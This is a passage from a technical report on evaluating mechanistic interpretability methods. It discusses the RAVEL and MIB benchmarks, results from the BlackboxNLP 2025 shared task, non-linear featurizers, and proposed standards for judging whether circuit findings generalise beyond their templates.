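The score rose from 48.6 in 2024 to 71.7, but the later evaluation used a different model, fewer attributes and a trained mask to choose the features, so the rise can't be credited to better SAEs alone. Small scoring choices also affect the results. An SAE never rebuilds a vector perfectly, so researchers have to decide whether to add the missing part back after patching. Karvonen and colleagues left it out because adding it often lowered the score by about 0.02, while Mueller and colleagues added it back.

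### A stronger search and its shortcuts

With DAS, someone has to choose which token to patch. Sun and colleagues automate this choice with a second neural network. The network takes a description such as "the country of a city" and both prompts, then picks the tokens to patch and the directions to patch along. On Llama3-8B, this method's average Disentangle score was 84.7, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. The main text doesn't specify whether the test used new entities or new templates.

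A search this flexible can score well without finding the feature. For example, if a network is trained to find the country feature and its input reveals which attribute each prompt is about, it can learn to patch where the answer will change only for prompts about the country, and where it won't for prompts about the language. Cause and Iso would both be high, although the chosen directions might carry both attributes. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the part of the prompt that names the attribute from the network.

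Letting the network blend vectors from many tokens created a second shortcut. Three versions trained on occupations all scored about 94% with blending. When each patched token had to take its value from a single token in the other prompt, one of the three failed entirely.

The positions that the search selects can also depend on the prompt template. In the later layers, the network often patched punctuation, such as curly brackets, in prompts written as data records. The researchers call these positions unintuitive because nobody had known they stored attributes. An ordinary sentence about Paris has no curly brackets, so a finding about them would not apply to corpus text, even if it held on new data records.

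### Country and language

In Llama2-7B, every supervised method had trouble changing a city's country without also changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude. Iso can hide this because it averages over the other attributes. If a feature for the country always changed the language but never changed the other four attributes, its Iso would still be 80. Multi-task DAS scored 82.7 for the country on unseen cities, so the language could still have changed most of the time.

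Huang and colleagues treat such failures as possible evidence of how the model organizes its knowledge. The best argument for this view is that five methods with different training objectives had trouble with the same pairs. The view also makes sense for country and language. If the model infers that Parisians speak French partly from the fact that Paris is in France, then changing the model's representation of Paris's country to Japan should also change the language, and a method that kept the language fixed would be suppressing a real connection.

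But all five methods patch one token in one layer and look for neurons or straight directions. They could therefore fail to separate an attribute that the model spreads over several tokens or stores in a more complicated form. On Llama3-8B, the network that could select which tokens to patch averaged 82 for cities, compared with 67 for multi-task DAS, and it patched more than one token about half the time. It still selected very similar directions for latitude and longitude.

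Whether a method appears to isolate a verb's attributes can depend heavily on the set-up. On unseen verbs in Llama2-7B, the DAS feature for the past tense changed the past tense in 92% of cases but preserved the other attributes in only 12%. The multi-task feature preserved the others in 88% of cases but changed the past tense in only 1%. On Llama3-8B, however, multi-task DAS averaged 74% for Cause and 80% for Iso on verbs, and Sun and colleagues' network reached 93% and 99%. The Llama2-7B results seem to reflect a true limit, since a feature that turns "walked" into "jumped" presumably encodes the verb itself and would turn "walks" into "jumps" too. Llama3-8B may keep these attributes further apart, or its test may have included verbs from the training set. The network may also have steered the model to the right answers instead of finding a feature the model already used.

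A method's failure to separate two attributes is therefore weak evidence that the model can't separate them, and even success is weak evidence that the model does if the method is very flexible. Cities that share a country but not a language, such as Geneva and Zurich, would give a more direct test because country can't explain the difference between them. Researchers could learn a language feature from such pairs and then patch it from Tokyo into Paris. If the model's outputs still placed Paris in France but gave its language as Japanese, the model would have a representation of language that doesn't depend on the country.

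## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

RAVEL covers only claims about where a model stores facts about an entity. In 2025 Mueller and colleagues included it in the larger *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB), which adds four other tasks and also scores circuits.

MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by how much they matter for a task, and the benchmark measures how well the top-ranked connections reproduce the model's behaviour. In the causal variable track, researchers start with a hypothesis about an intermediate step, such as "the model computes whether to carry a one". A method must then find features that hold the result of that step. Patching tests whether changing those features changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts.

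*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark and lists the size of each dataset.

| Task | Example | Training items | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | What is the sum of 13 and 25? | 34,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
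| Subtraction | The same with a difference | 17,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Artificial multiple choice (MCQA) | A box is brown. What color is a box? | 110 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC, easy | School science questions | 2,251 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC, challenge | Harder science questions | 1,119 | 586 | 586 |

The RAVEL part has 100,000 training items and a single test set of 1,000. Researchers can download everything except the private test sets. To get a score on those, they upload their circuits or featurizer, and the benchmark's server runs the test.

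The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues focus on model-task pairs where the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly. They also fix the counterfactual input for every item, so different methods are tested on the same task with the same patches. This removes one of the choices that make faithfulness scores from different papers hard to compare.

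### New names, other wordings and real questions

Only one of MIB's tests, the private IOI set, is a true held-out shift. Its names and objects appear in neither the training data nor the public test set, so a method can't have been fitted to them. The set puts new words in a familiar sentence, which is the mildest change in this report's ordering. Every name is still a single token in all four models.

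The arithmetic questions come in six wordings, which is more variety than most circuit studies have, but Arad and colleagues don't mention holding out any wording for testing. An average over the six can also hide a failure on one, just as averages over IOI sentences hid rare failures.

ARC is the most natural text in the benchmark. People wrote its questions to test schoolchildren, so they count as corpus text, although each has a fixed layout with four lettered options. This layout makes the questions easier to patch than ordinary corpus text, because a researcher can create a matched prompt by moving the right answer to another letter without rewording the question.

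The artificial questions have the same layout, and the prompt contains the answer, so they test whether a model can handle multiple choice without requiring any knowledge of science. On ARC, a method searches for a new circuit using ARC's own training data. MIB doesn't take a circuit found on the artificial questions and run it on ARC, so the scores show whether a *method* still works on real questions, but not whether a *finding* from artificial questions carries over to them.

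### Two areas on one curve

Circuit papers usually choose a size for their circuit and report its faithfulness. MIB instead scores nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, and draws a curve of faithfulness against size. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the connections, the two scores are

CPR = area under f(k)

CMD = area between f(k) and 1

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is best at 0, which means the circuit gives the right answer the same advantage as the full model does at every circuit size.

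Suppose that a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.6 at every size up to half the model and 1.4 at every larger size. Then

CPR = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.0

CMD = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4

A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would also have a CPR of 1.0, but its CMD would be 0. CMD is the better score for testing an explanation of what the model does, because it adds up undershooting and overshooting instead of letting them cancel out, as CPR does. A very high CPR is a warning that the circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the model does, as the IOI circuit did when Nainani and colleagues repeated both names.

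Because both scores are areas, they depend mostly on large circuits. The six smallest sizes run from 0.1% to 5% of the connections, which is a twentieth of the horizontal axis. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% and matched the model perfectly from 2% would have a CMD of about 0.015. The curve itself is more useful to someone who wants a circuit small enough to read.

### Circuits on templates and on school questions

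Random circuits have a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, about what one would expect if a random half of a model's connections recovered nothing and faithfulness then rose linearly to 1 for the full model. The table shows how much better the gradient-based methods do in Llama-3.1 8B, the only model with a score on every task.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Artificial multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
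|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, averages | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactuals | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to quickly estimate the effect of patching in either an average or a counterfactual value. The two EAP-IG methods combine gradients from several points between the original and the counterfactual, which gives a better estimate when the effect of a patch isn't proportional to its size.

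All the gradient methods beat random circuits by a wide margin, including on real questions. But their scores in Llama get worse from left to right, and their ranking changes. EAP-IG on activations ties for first on IOI and arithmetic but comes last on both sets of science questions, so choosing a method by its results on templates could mean choosing the wrong one for ARC.

Naturalness may not be the reason. In Gemma-2 2B, the same three counterfactual methods scored 0.06 to 0.08 on the artificial questions and 0.04 on the easy science questions, so the circuits were slightly better on real text. ARC questions also differ from the artificial ones in length and in the knowledge they require, and a circuit that includes the model's knowledge of science might need more connections.

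MIB also includes a fifth model with a known IOI circuit, which is used to test whether a method finds the right connections. Higher scores are better, and random ranking scored 0.44. EAP-IG on activations scored highest, at 0.81. EAP-IG on inputs scored lowest of the five variants, at 0.71, although its CMD on IOI was between 0.01 and 0.04 in the four ordinary models. EAP with averages recovered the known circuit better than EAP-IG on inputs did (0.78) but had a much worse CMD in GPT-2 small (0.29). The comparison is loose because the two measures come from different models, but it suggests that a circuit can match a model's output closely without containing the connections that the model relies on.

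### The letter and its position

For multiple choice, Mueller and colleagues propose that a model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. A pair of questions with different letters can distinguish the two variables, position and letter.

Suppose the original question has options A to D and the right answer is D. The counterfactual has options P to S and the right answer is Q, the second option. Patching the letter should make the model answer "Q". Patching the position should make it answer "B", the second option in the original question. "B" is not the right answer to either question, so a patch that carries the whole answer across would fail the position test.

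The table gives the percentage of patches with the expected result on the artificial questions, at each method's best layer.

| Method | Gemma: letter | Gemma: position | Llama: letter | Llama: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 97 | 93 | 100 | 91 |
| Mask over neurons | 99 | 84 | 100 | 73 |
| Mask over principal components | 96 | 81 | 99 | 74 |
| Mask over SAE features | 90 | 65 | 99 | 65 |
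| Whole vector | 100 | 77 | 100 | 68 |

We can learn little about the methods from their scores for the letter, because patching the whole vector works every time. Once a model has computed the letter, the vector may contain nothing else for a patch to disturb. The scores for the position are more informative, and DAS does much better than the other methods. Selecting SAE features does worse than patching the whole vector in both models. In Qwen, however, patching the whole vector scores 99% even for the position, so the test no longer separates good methods from bad ones.

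Averaging scores over layers is stricter and gives a fuller picture. For the letter in Gemma, DAS averaged 95%, SAE features 73% and the whole vector 61%. DAS can evidently find the letter at layers where it is mixed with other information.

The shared task's tables omit ARC and IOI for this track because nobody submitted a featurizer for them. Mueller and colleagues conclude that across MIB as a whole, as on RAVEL, supervised methods perform best and SAE features are no better than neurons.

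### Carrying the one

The lowest scores come from addition. In 17 + 25, the units add to 12, so a child writes down 2 and carries 1 to the tens, which gives 42. The hypothesis is that the model also stores the carried 1 as a separate variable. If researchers patch in that variable from a sum without a carry, such as 11 + 23, the model should drop the extra 1 from the tens and answer 32.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B, average (best layer) | Llama-3.1 8B, average (best layer) |
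|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over SAE features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

In Gemma, DAS at its best layer does no better than patching the whole vector. In Llama it does 20 points better, which suggests that Llama represents something related to the carry, but a third of the patches still fail.

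The simplest explanation is that the models don't add column by column. Nothing in their training requires it, and *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a 2025 paper that Arad and colleagues cite, describes models in its subtitle as doing maths with a "bag of heuristics". A model might combine a rough estimate of the total with a separate guess at the last digit. The carry would then affect the answer, but the model wouldn't represent it as a single value that a patch could swap.

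The model might also store the carry in a form that a linear method can't isolate. One competition entry tested something close to this by adding a non-linear step to DAS. In Llama it scored 53% on average and 65% at its best layer, almost exactly the same as ordinary DAS. This is weak evidence for the first explanation, since it comes from only one entry with a mild non-linearity.

A low score in this track can therefore be evidence against the hypothesis rather than the method, and the benchmark alone isn't enough to tell which. It is reasonable to blame the weaker methods for their low scores on the position of an answer, because DAS succeeds there, but not for low scores on the carry, where every method does poorly.

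### What the competition added

The shared task took place in 2025 as part of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Three teams submitted eight methods for circuits, and one team submitted two featurizers.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues) combines existing methods. Its parallel ensemble averages the scores that EAP and the two EAP-IG methods give each connection. Its sequential ensemble uses the scores from a fast method as the starting point for a slower one, which learns which connections to prune. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

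Yaniv Nikankin's team worked on the step after scoring, where researchers choose which connections to keep. They had noticed that a connection can help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another. Their *bootstrapped edge selection* has three steps:

1. Resample the training prompts many times and score every connection on each sample.
2. Drop the connections whose scores change sign between samples.
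3. Build the circuit from the rest, with a fixed share reserved for connections that help the right answer.

They also replaced the usual greedy choice of connections with an optimization over the whole circuit.

The gains in CMD were small because the baselines were already close to zero. On IOI in GPT-2 small, bootstrapping and the parallel ensemble both scored 0.02, compared with 0.03 for the best baselines. On multiple choice in Qwen, the hybrid ensemble scored 0.04 and the best baseline scored 0.05. Bootstrapping improved the score for easy science questions in Gemma from 0.04 to 0.03, but on multiple choice in Llama it scored 0.45, five times the best baseline's 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

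The hybrid ensemble made larger gains in CPR. On IOI it scored 2.43 in GPT-2 small and 1.88 in Qwen, while the best baselines scored 2.30 and 1.63. A CPR of 2.43 means the circuits favour the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does, so they perform IOI well but describe GPT-2 poorly.

Nicolò Brunello's team scored whole paths through the network instead of single connections. Their method matched the best CMD in GPT-2 small (0.02), but its CMD on the same task in Qwen was 0.57, not far from that of a random circuit. A method's performance can evidently depend on the model as much as a finding depends on its prompts.

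None of these methods is designed to handle a change of text. Resampling the training prompts removes connections that are unstable across prompts of the same kind, but a connection that depends entirely on the template could still pass that check.

The gains were much larger for featurizers. Lea Hirlimann's team extended DAS in two ways. Their *orthogonal* version passes the features through a function that squashes large values, and their *non-linear* version adds a small neural network that mixes the features before squashing them. The table compares both versions with DAS at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

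| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Multiple choice: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 | 91 |
| Orthogonal | 89 | 79 | 79 | – |
| Non-linear | 89 | 78 | 79 | 94 |

The largest gain on RAVEL's attributes since MIB appeared is 15 points, on the country attribute of cities. The small neural network contributed almost nothing to this gain, since the simpler orthogonal version did equally well.

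### Can a flexible map find anything?

Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear featurizer could find features that the model doesn't have. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the best argument for this concern. It proves that with no limit on the featurizer, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it.

The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that some set of activations at each layer leads to each possible output. A flexible enough map can then identify an input from its activations and rearrange them so that each swap leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map does the algorithm's intermediate steps, and the network does none of them.

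Sutter and colleagues show that researchers can learn such maps in practice. They used IOI sentences and a variable for the order of the names, which is ABAB in "A and B … A gave it to" and ABBA in "A and B … B gave it to". Flipping the variable should flip the answer. Their map was a reversible neural network trained on a million patches in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

The patches gave the expected answer 100% of the time in models with random weights, which can't do IOI. A linear map of the kind that DAS uses gave much more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, its score rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The researchers say that this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't formally justify the intuition. Some information in networks seems to be non-linear, and a linear method would miss it.

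#### What new names rule out

In that experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated it on the largest model with entirely different names in the two sets. The flexible map now failed on the untrained model, which suggests that it had relied on patterns specific to particular names. On the trained model, it still worked perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well.

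Just swapping one list of first names for another distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had learned nothing, which an ordinary test set couldn't do. This is one of the strongest arguments for using held-out shifts in interpretability.

However, it only rules out memorization. A map can also work on new inputs by computing the variable itself. Another of Sutter and colleagues' experiments shows why this matters. They trained small networks on a logical task that has two natural solutions, which always give the same output:

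- (P and Q) or (Q and R)
- Q and (P or R)

P, Q and R each stand for whether two vectors in the input are equal. The researchers trained one network to use the first solution. With a linear map, the first solution fitted almost perfectly from the second layer on, while the second solution reached only about 75%. With a non-linear map, both fitted almost perfectly. The non-linear map fitted the second solution even though the researchers had not trained the network to use it and the test inputs were new random vectors.

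A held-out test therefore can't distinguish between two hypotheses if the map is powerful enough to make both true on new data. Limiting the map's power helps more, and so does running the same method on a model with random weights. A high score on that model comes from the map, since the model has learned nothing. But a method can pass this control and still attribute the wrong algorithm to a trained model, as the logical task shows.

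#### The entries in the competition

It is unclear how far the objection applies to Hirlimann's team. Arad and colleagues say the team used the added neural network only during training. If the final featurizer is an ordinary rotation, it is no more flexible than DAS at test time, and the non-linear part only helped find a better rotation. The similar scores for the two versions also fit this reading, since a map that created the variable itself should have scored higher with the extra flexibility.

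MIB's private IOI set could have helped settle the matter because it replaces the names, the same change that exposed the flexible map on an untrained model. But the team submitted nothing for IOI, so their results come from RAVEL, multiple choice and addition, for which the benchmark describes no comparable shift. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone concludes that these features belong to the model.

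### Public and private scores

mib-bench's *leaderboard*, on the website Hugging Face, is where researchers submit their methods. In the benchmark's README, Mueller and colleagues explain that it shows scores on the private test sets and limit each user to two submissions a week. The limit matters because anyone who could submit hundreds of variants could tune a method to the private set without ever seeing it. Arad and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the leaderboard would stay open after the competition.

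Private scores protect well against this kind of tuning, but they don't measure how much a finding's score drops on new text. Measuring that drop requires two scores for the same circuit, one with familiar names and one with new ones. Neither the leaderboard nor the shared task's tables list public and private scores together, so readers can't use them to calculate what fraction of a score remains on new text. The missing score would be easy to get, since researchers can run the public test themselves before they submit.

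The competition's tables list all scores as private, but the baseline rows match the scores that Mueller and colleagues had published for the public test sets. If those rows are public scores, the new methods were tested on unseen names in IOI, while the baselines were tested on familiar ones. A difference of 0.01 in CMD could then come from the names as easily as from the method.

Comparing public and private scores would reveal less on the other tasks. Their public and private sets have no described difference in the kind of question, so a gap would mostly show that someone had tuned a method too closely to the public data or that the sample was small.

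The artificial multiple-choice set is very small. If a method succeeds on 90% of 50 questions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 points either way. With 1,000 questions it would be 2 points. Each question can appear with several kinds of counterfactual, which adds some information, but less than the same number of new questions would.

Two methods are easier to compare when they are tested on the same 50 questions, because only the questions on which their results differ matter. Even if one method does better on all of those, there must be at least six of them, a gap of 12 percentage points, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The non-linear featurizer's lead over DAS for the position of the answer, 94% to 91%, is far below that threshold, as are many of the differences between methods in MIB's multiple-choice results. Reporting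 the best of many layers also raises every score a little, because the layer that scores best on 50 questions does so partly by luck.

DAS beats SAE features by at least 26 points for the position, well beyond this noise. The orthogonal featurizer's 15-point gain for a city's country is also well beyond it, because RAVEL's test set has 1,000 items.

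## Proposed standards for how far a finding must hold

MIB compares methods but does not define a score at which a finding counts as general. Since 2024, researchers have proposed standards that could fill this gap, mostly in position papers. These proposals differ widely in what they would require researchers to test, and only one of those below limits how much an effect may weaken on new prompts.

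### What the proposals require

Vilas and colleagues propose the most demanding standard, but they give no numbers. They think an account of a mechanism should cover the prompts that users write and also explain when the behaviour fails. A model might fail to recall a fact because the fact wasn't in its training data, or because the question was worded unusually. These failures presumably have different causes inside the model, so a good account of factual recall should distinguish them.

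They also recommend *severe tests*, which are experiments that would probably expose a wrong account. The sentences that open with "At the office" were a severe test of whether Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit follows subjects, but the 80 Wikipedia sentences were not.

Another approach is to start from natural text. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in real use and edits the prompts to find what caused it. They tested whether tools that read a model's activations help AI agents predict the results of these edits. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. A finding could hold on every paraphrase of its template and still not help an agent predict the results of such edits.

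Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a pipeline with three stages:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and check it on new models.
2. **Intervene.** Change the mechanism directly, with controls and at several strengths.
3. **Validate.** Test the claim outside the original distribution without readjusting any settings.

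Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses missed the thresholds he had registered, so the pipeline can reject claims. The surviving claim held in all 160 cases of the final stage, which went outside the original distribution by testing at 12.5 times the original scale. It did not test more natural text. For the agreement circuit, the ban on readjusting settings would probably rule out Yao and colleagues' practice of recomputing the average activations for each new kind of sentence.

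*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) proposes a milder standard. Authors would say in the abstract whether they claim a cause or only an association, and list the assumptions behind any causal claim. They would also test each main assumption, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it. For a circuit found on a template, one such assumption is that the model handles other wordings of the task the same way.

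### Mechanistic Validity and its 30% rule

Mechanistic Validity is an online framework for assessing claims that a particular component of a model performs a particular computation. It covers five kinds of validity and treats a claim as only as strong as the weakest of these. Its section on external validity, last updated in May 2026, uses ideas from drug testing and has six criteria.

| Criterion | Pass mark |
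|---|---|
| E1, reach | The intervention changes the target's activation more than five times as much as a neighbour's |
| E2, graded response | The effect grows steadily over at least five intervention strengths |
| E3, selectivity | The effect on the task is more than three times the effect on a related task |
| E4, magnitude | The circuit recovers at least 70% of the behaviour on held-out prompts and clearly beats random components |
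| E5, robustness | The effect falls by no more than 30% across at least two prompt variants, and appears in another model of the same family |
| E6, other architectures | The mechanism matches one in another model family, by a criterion set in advance |

The 30% rule is the first half of E5. A finding that fails it can't rise above the third of the framework's five levels of confidence, because Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* requires robustness for moving up.

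Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies the criteria to the IOI circuit and rates its robustness as partial. The circuit works with new names and with either name order, but the case study finds no systematic tests on other syntax or on prompts without a template. It also concludes that the original claim about "the IOI task" goes slightly beyond the evidence.

That conclusion seems fair, but the assessment mistakenly lists, in two places, an 87% drop in performance when researchers ablate the circuit. Wang and colleagues' 87% was the share of performance that the circuit kept on its own.

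The framework also has two versions of E5. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E5* sets a lower minimum, under which researchers need to report only one of three tests. It lists them "in ascending strength":

- The circuit is about as faithful on a new set of prompts, such as 15 new IOI templates with different names, verbs and sentence structures.
- A classifier that recognises the circuit from a model's weights also works on a model of another size.
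- A result from one task template transfers to other templates.

Of all the proposals, this list comes closest to an explicit order of levels. Its middle step changes the model, not the text, so the list doesn't rank text by naturalness. A researcher could meet the minimum with that step and never try a new sentence. The pass mark for the classifier is also very low, because any score above zero is enough.

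### Applying the rule to the agreement circuit

Yao and colleagues' results provide a test case for the stricter version. Their circuit scored 78% for necessity and 83% for sufficiency on the discovery template. A relative fall of 30% would lower these scores to about 55% and 58%.

| Sentences | Necessity | Share kept | Sufficiency | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 73% | 0.94 | 82% | 0.99 |
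| No distractor | 67% | 0.86 | 78% | 0.94 |
| Adverb before the verb | – | – | 42% | 0.51 |

The circuit passes easily on the Wikipedia sentences and on the sentences without a distractor. It fails on the sentences with an adverb, for which Yao and colleagues measured only sufficiency. A researcher who picked the first two rows as the two prompt variants would therefore have declared the circuit robust, but not if they had included the adverb.

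They tested sufficiency on twelve variants, including the Wikipedia sentences, and it failed only on the adverb variant. Someone who picked two of the twelve at random would miss that failure five times out of six. The rule is therefore easy to pass by luck, and even easier for anyone who has already seen the results.

It is also unclear whether every variant has to pass or only their average. Scores on the adverb and Wikipedia sentences average 62%, or 0.75 of the original score. The finding would therefore pass on average, even though the circuit loses half its effect on one of the two.

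The term "effect magnitude" is also ambiguous. Ablating the circuit lowers the agreement gap by 2.72 on the discovery template and by about 4.35 on sentences without a distractor. The effect is therefore 60% larger in absolute terms but 14% smaller as a share of the gap. Both measures give the same verdict here, but they might not on other data.

A rule that limits only drops in faithfulness would still accept circuits whose faithfulness rises above 1, as the IOI circuit's did on sentences with repeated names. A better rule would limit how far faithfulness can be from 1 in either direction, a distance that MIB's CMD score measures.

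#### The other model

The second half of E5 is harder to apply. In Yao and colleagues' ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the leading head for agreement was on average 83% of the way through the layers, compared with 81% in Pythia-1b. The circuit passes if E5 requires only a head with a similar role in a similar place. We don't know whether it passes if the neurons must match too, because there is no full circuit for the smaller model.

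Trott (2025) lists five ways two models can share a mechanism in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The parts may do the same job, sit in similar positions, appear at similar points in training, connect to other parts in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights. Trott tested position and timing for heads that attend to the previous word, using ten natural stories and nine runs of each of four Pythia sizes. The heads appeared at very similar points in training, but their positions varied considerably. The same comparison could therefore pass or fail depending on the kind of similarity chosen, so researchers should name that kind before they look for a match.

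### An audit of how researchers word their claims

Evidence can meet a standard while the claim built on it goes further. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, looked at how often this happens. They use a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three kinds of causal claim:

- **Association:** one can read the subject's number from a head's output.
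- **Intervention:** patching the head changes the verb, on average, over the tested sentences.
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular sentence, the model would have chosen "are" if the head's output had been different.

Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't justify a claim further down the list. The line between the last two kinds is debatable for a neural network, because researchers can rerun the same sentence with a single value changed. Joshi and colleagues reply that a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed during the change.

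In the audit, Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, with some human oversight. For each claim, it rated how strong a claim the method could support and how strong a claim the wording suggested. Patching, for example, supports a claim about interventions, but phrases like "the circuit" or "this head encodes number" counted as counterfactual claims. Of the 185 claims the model could score, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than the method supported. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the overstatement. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%.

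Joshi and colleagues stress that the figure measures how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong. Twelve of the 99 cases rested only on conventional phrases. Excluding those cases lowers the figure to 47%, and they describe 47–54% as the robust range.

That range looks too narrow. When seven language models rated the same claims independently, their figures ran from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 itself gave 42% with a fixed prompt. The criteria aren't fully settled either, since "encodes" counts as a counterfactual claim in the audit but as an association in the same paper's checklist. It is reasonable to conclude that overstatement is common, but not that it affects half of all claims.

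The scale ranks kinds of causal claim, regardless of how natural the text is. A probe tested on thousands of Wikipedia sentences still shows only an association, while patching on a single template shows the effect of an intervention. The 53.5% therefore doesn't count papers that extended a finding from one template to a whole task, which Joshi and colleagues discuss as a separate problem. Their checklist has authors write down what they varied and where the claim stops applying.

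### Objections to pass marks

Nothing special happens at 30%, and Mechanistic Validity doesn't explain why the limit isn't 20% or 40%. Its *Verdicts* defends broad levels of confidence by arguing that a single score would suggest more precision than the evidence has. The same argument counts against a rule that separates a fall of 29% from one of 31%.

A limit on how far a score may fall is still useful if researchers set it in advance, because they then can't decide afterwards that a fall of 45% was acceptable. The limit is easier to interpret alongside a measure of noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues for treating circuits as statistical estimates, which vary with the sample. If scores from two random halves of the discovery prompts differ by 15%, a fall of 20% on a paraphrase is weak evidence that the finding doesn't hold.

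Another weakness of absolute pass marks, such as the 70% in E4, is that a researcher can pass or fail by choosing the ablation. In Mechanistic Validity's own case study, the IOI circuit's faithfulness is 87% with one kind of ablation and below 50% with others. Miller and colleagues trace part of this difference to the original test, which ablated whole heads outside the circuit and so left in place some connections that the claimed circuit doesn't include. A relative limit is less sensitive to such choices, provided the ablation stays the same at every level.

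#### When the model itself does worse

A circuit's score can also fall because the model no longer shows the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain. That doesn't account for the adverb result, since Pythia-1b still gets agreement right in that case.

Researchers can allow a third verdict, unscoreable, alongside passed and failed. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, gives every registered prediction one of these three verdicts. A prediction is unscoreable if the measurement or intervention behind it didn't meet a validity condition, and it is never later counted as a pass or a failure. A circuit could likewise be marked unscoreable on any kind of text where the model's accuracy falls below a level set beforehand.

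A result that can't be scored shouldn't count as a success. Vilas and colleagues want an account of a mechanism to explain failures too, and a researcher who claims to explain how a model does a task can't ignore all the text the model handles badly.

#### Keeping only the right answers

Many researchers avoid the problem by dropping the items the model gets wrong. This changes the sample, especially on natural text, where models make more mistakes. The remaining items may also be those most like the template.

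Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 template sentences right but only 50 of 100 corpus sentences. On both kinds of text, the circuit gives the same answer as the model for 90% of the sentences the model gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. If researchers score only the sentences the model gets right, the circuit keeps all of its performance. If they score every sentence, agreement with the model falls from 86.5% on templates to 55% on the corpus. The circuit then keeps 64% of its performance and fails the 30% rule.

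Researchers should report both figures, since both are valid: one shows whether the circuit explains the model's successes, and the other shows whether it explains the model's behaviour as a whole. Requiring a minimum accuracy across the whole set of sentences also distorts the test less than filtering sentences one by one, because it doesn't change the mix of sentences.

#### Several mechanisms at once

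Natural text often gives a model more than one way to reach an answer, so ablating a circuit may matter less even though the circuit works exactly as it did on simpler text. Ablating a head may also matter less because later parts of the model can partly make up for it, by an amount that varies from one input to the next, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

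Scoring necessity and sufficiency separately helps show what has changed. If necessity falls but sufficiency holds, the circuit can still control the answer, and a second route or a repair is a likely explanation. Results for the sentences without a distractor lean toward this pattern, with shares of 0.86 and 0.94, although the recomputed averages make the necessity figure less certain. If sufficiency also falls, the circuit has lost some of its control. Measuring necessity on the adverb sentences would show how much the model still depends on the circuit there.

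Hu and colleagues oppose static checklists for a related reason. A mechanism may stay the same at one level of description and change at another. For example, different components may carry out the same algorithm, which a fixed test of the components would count as a failure. The opposite happened with IOI, where the model reused the same heads on sentences that the three-step algorithm couldn't handle. A single verdict on "the circuit" would hide either result, so researchers should always state which claim passed or failed.

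#### Claims about a template only

Some researchers might object that a test on Wikipedia is irrelevant because they never claimed anything beyond their template. This is fair if the paper limits its claim that way. Mechanistic Validity accepts narrow claims, and its highest level of confidence is "validated within scope".

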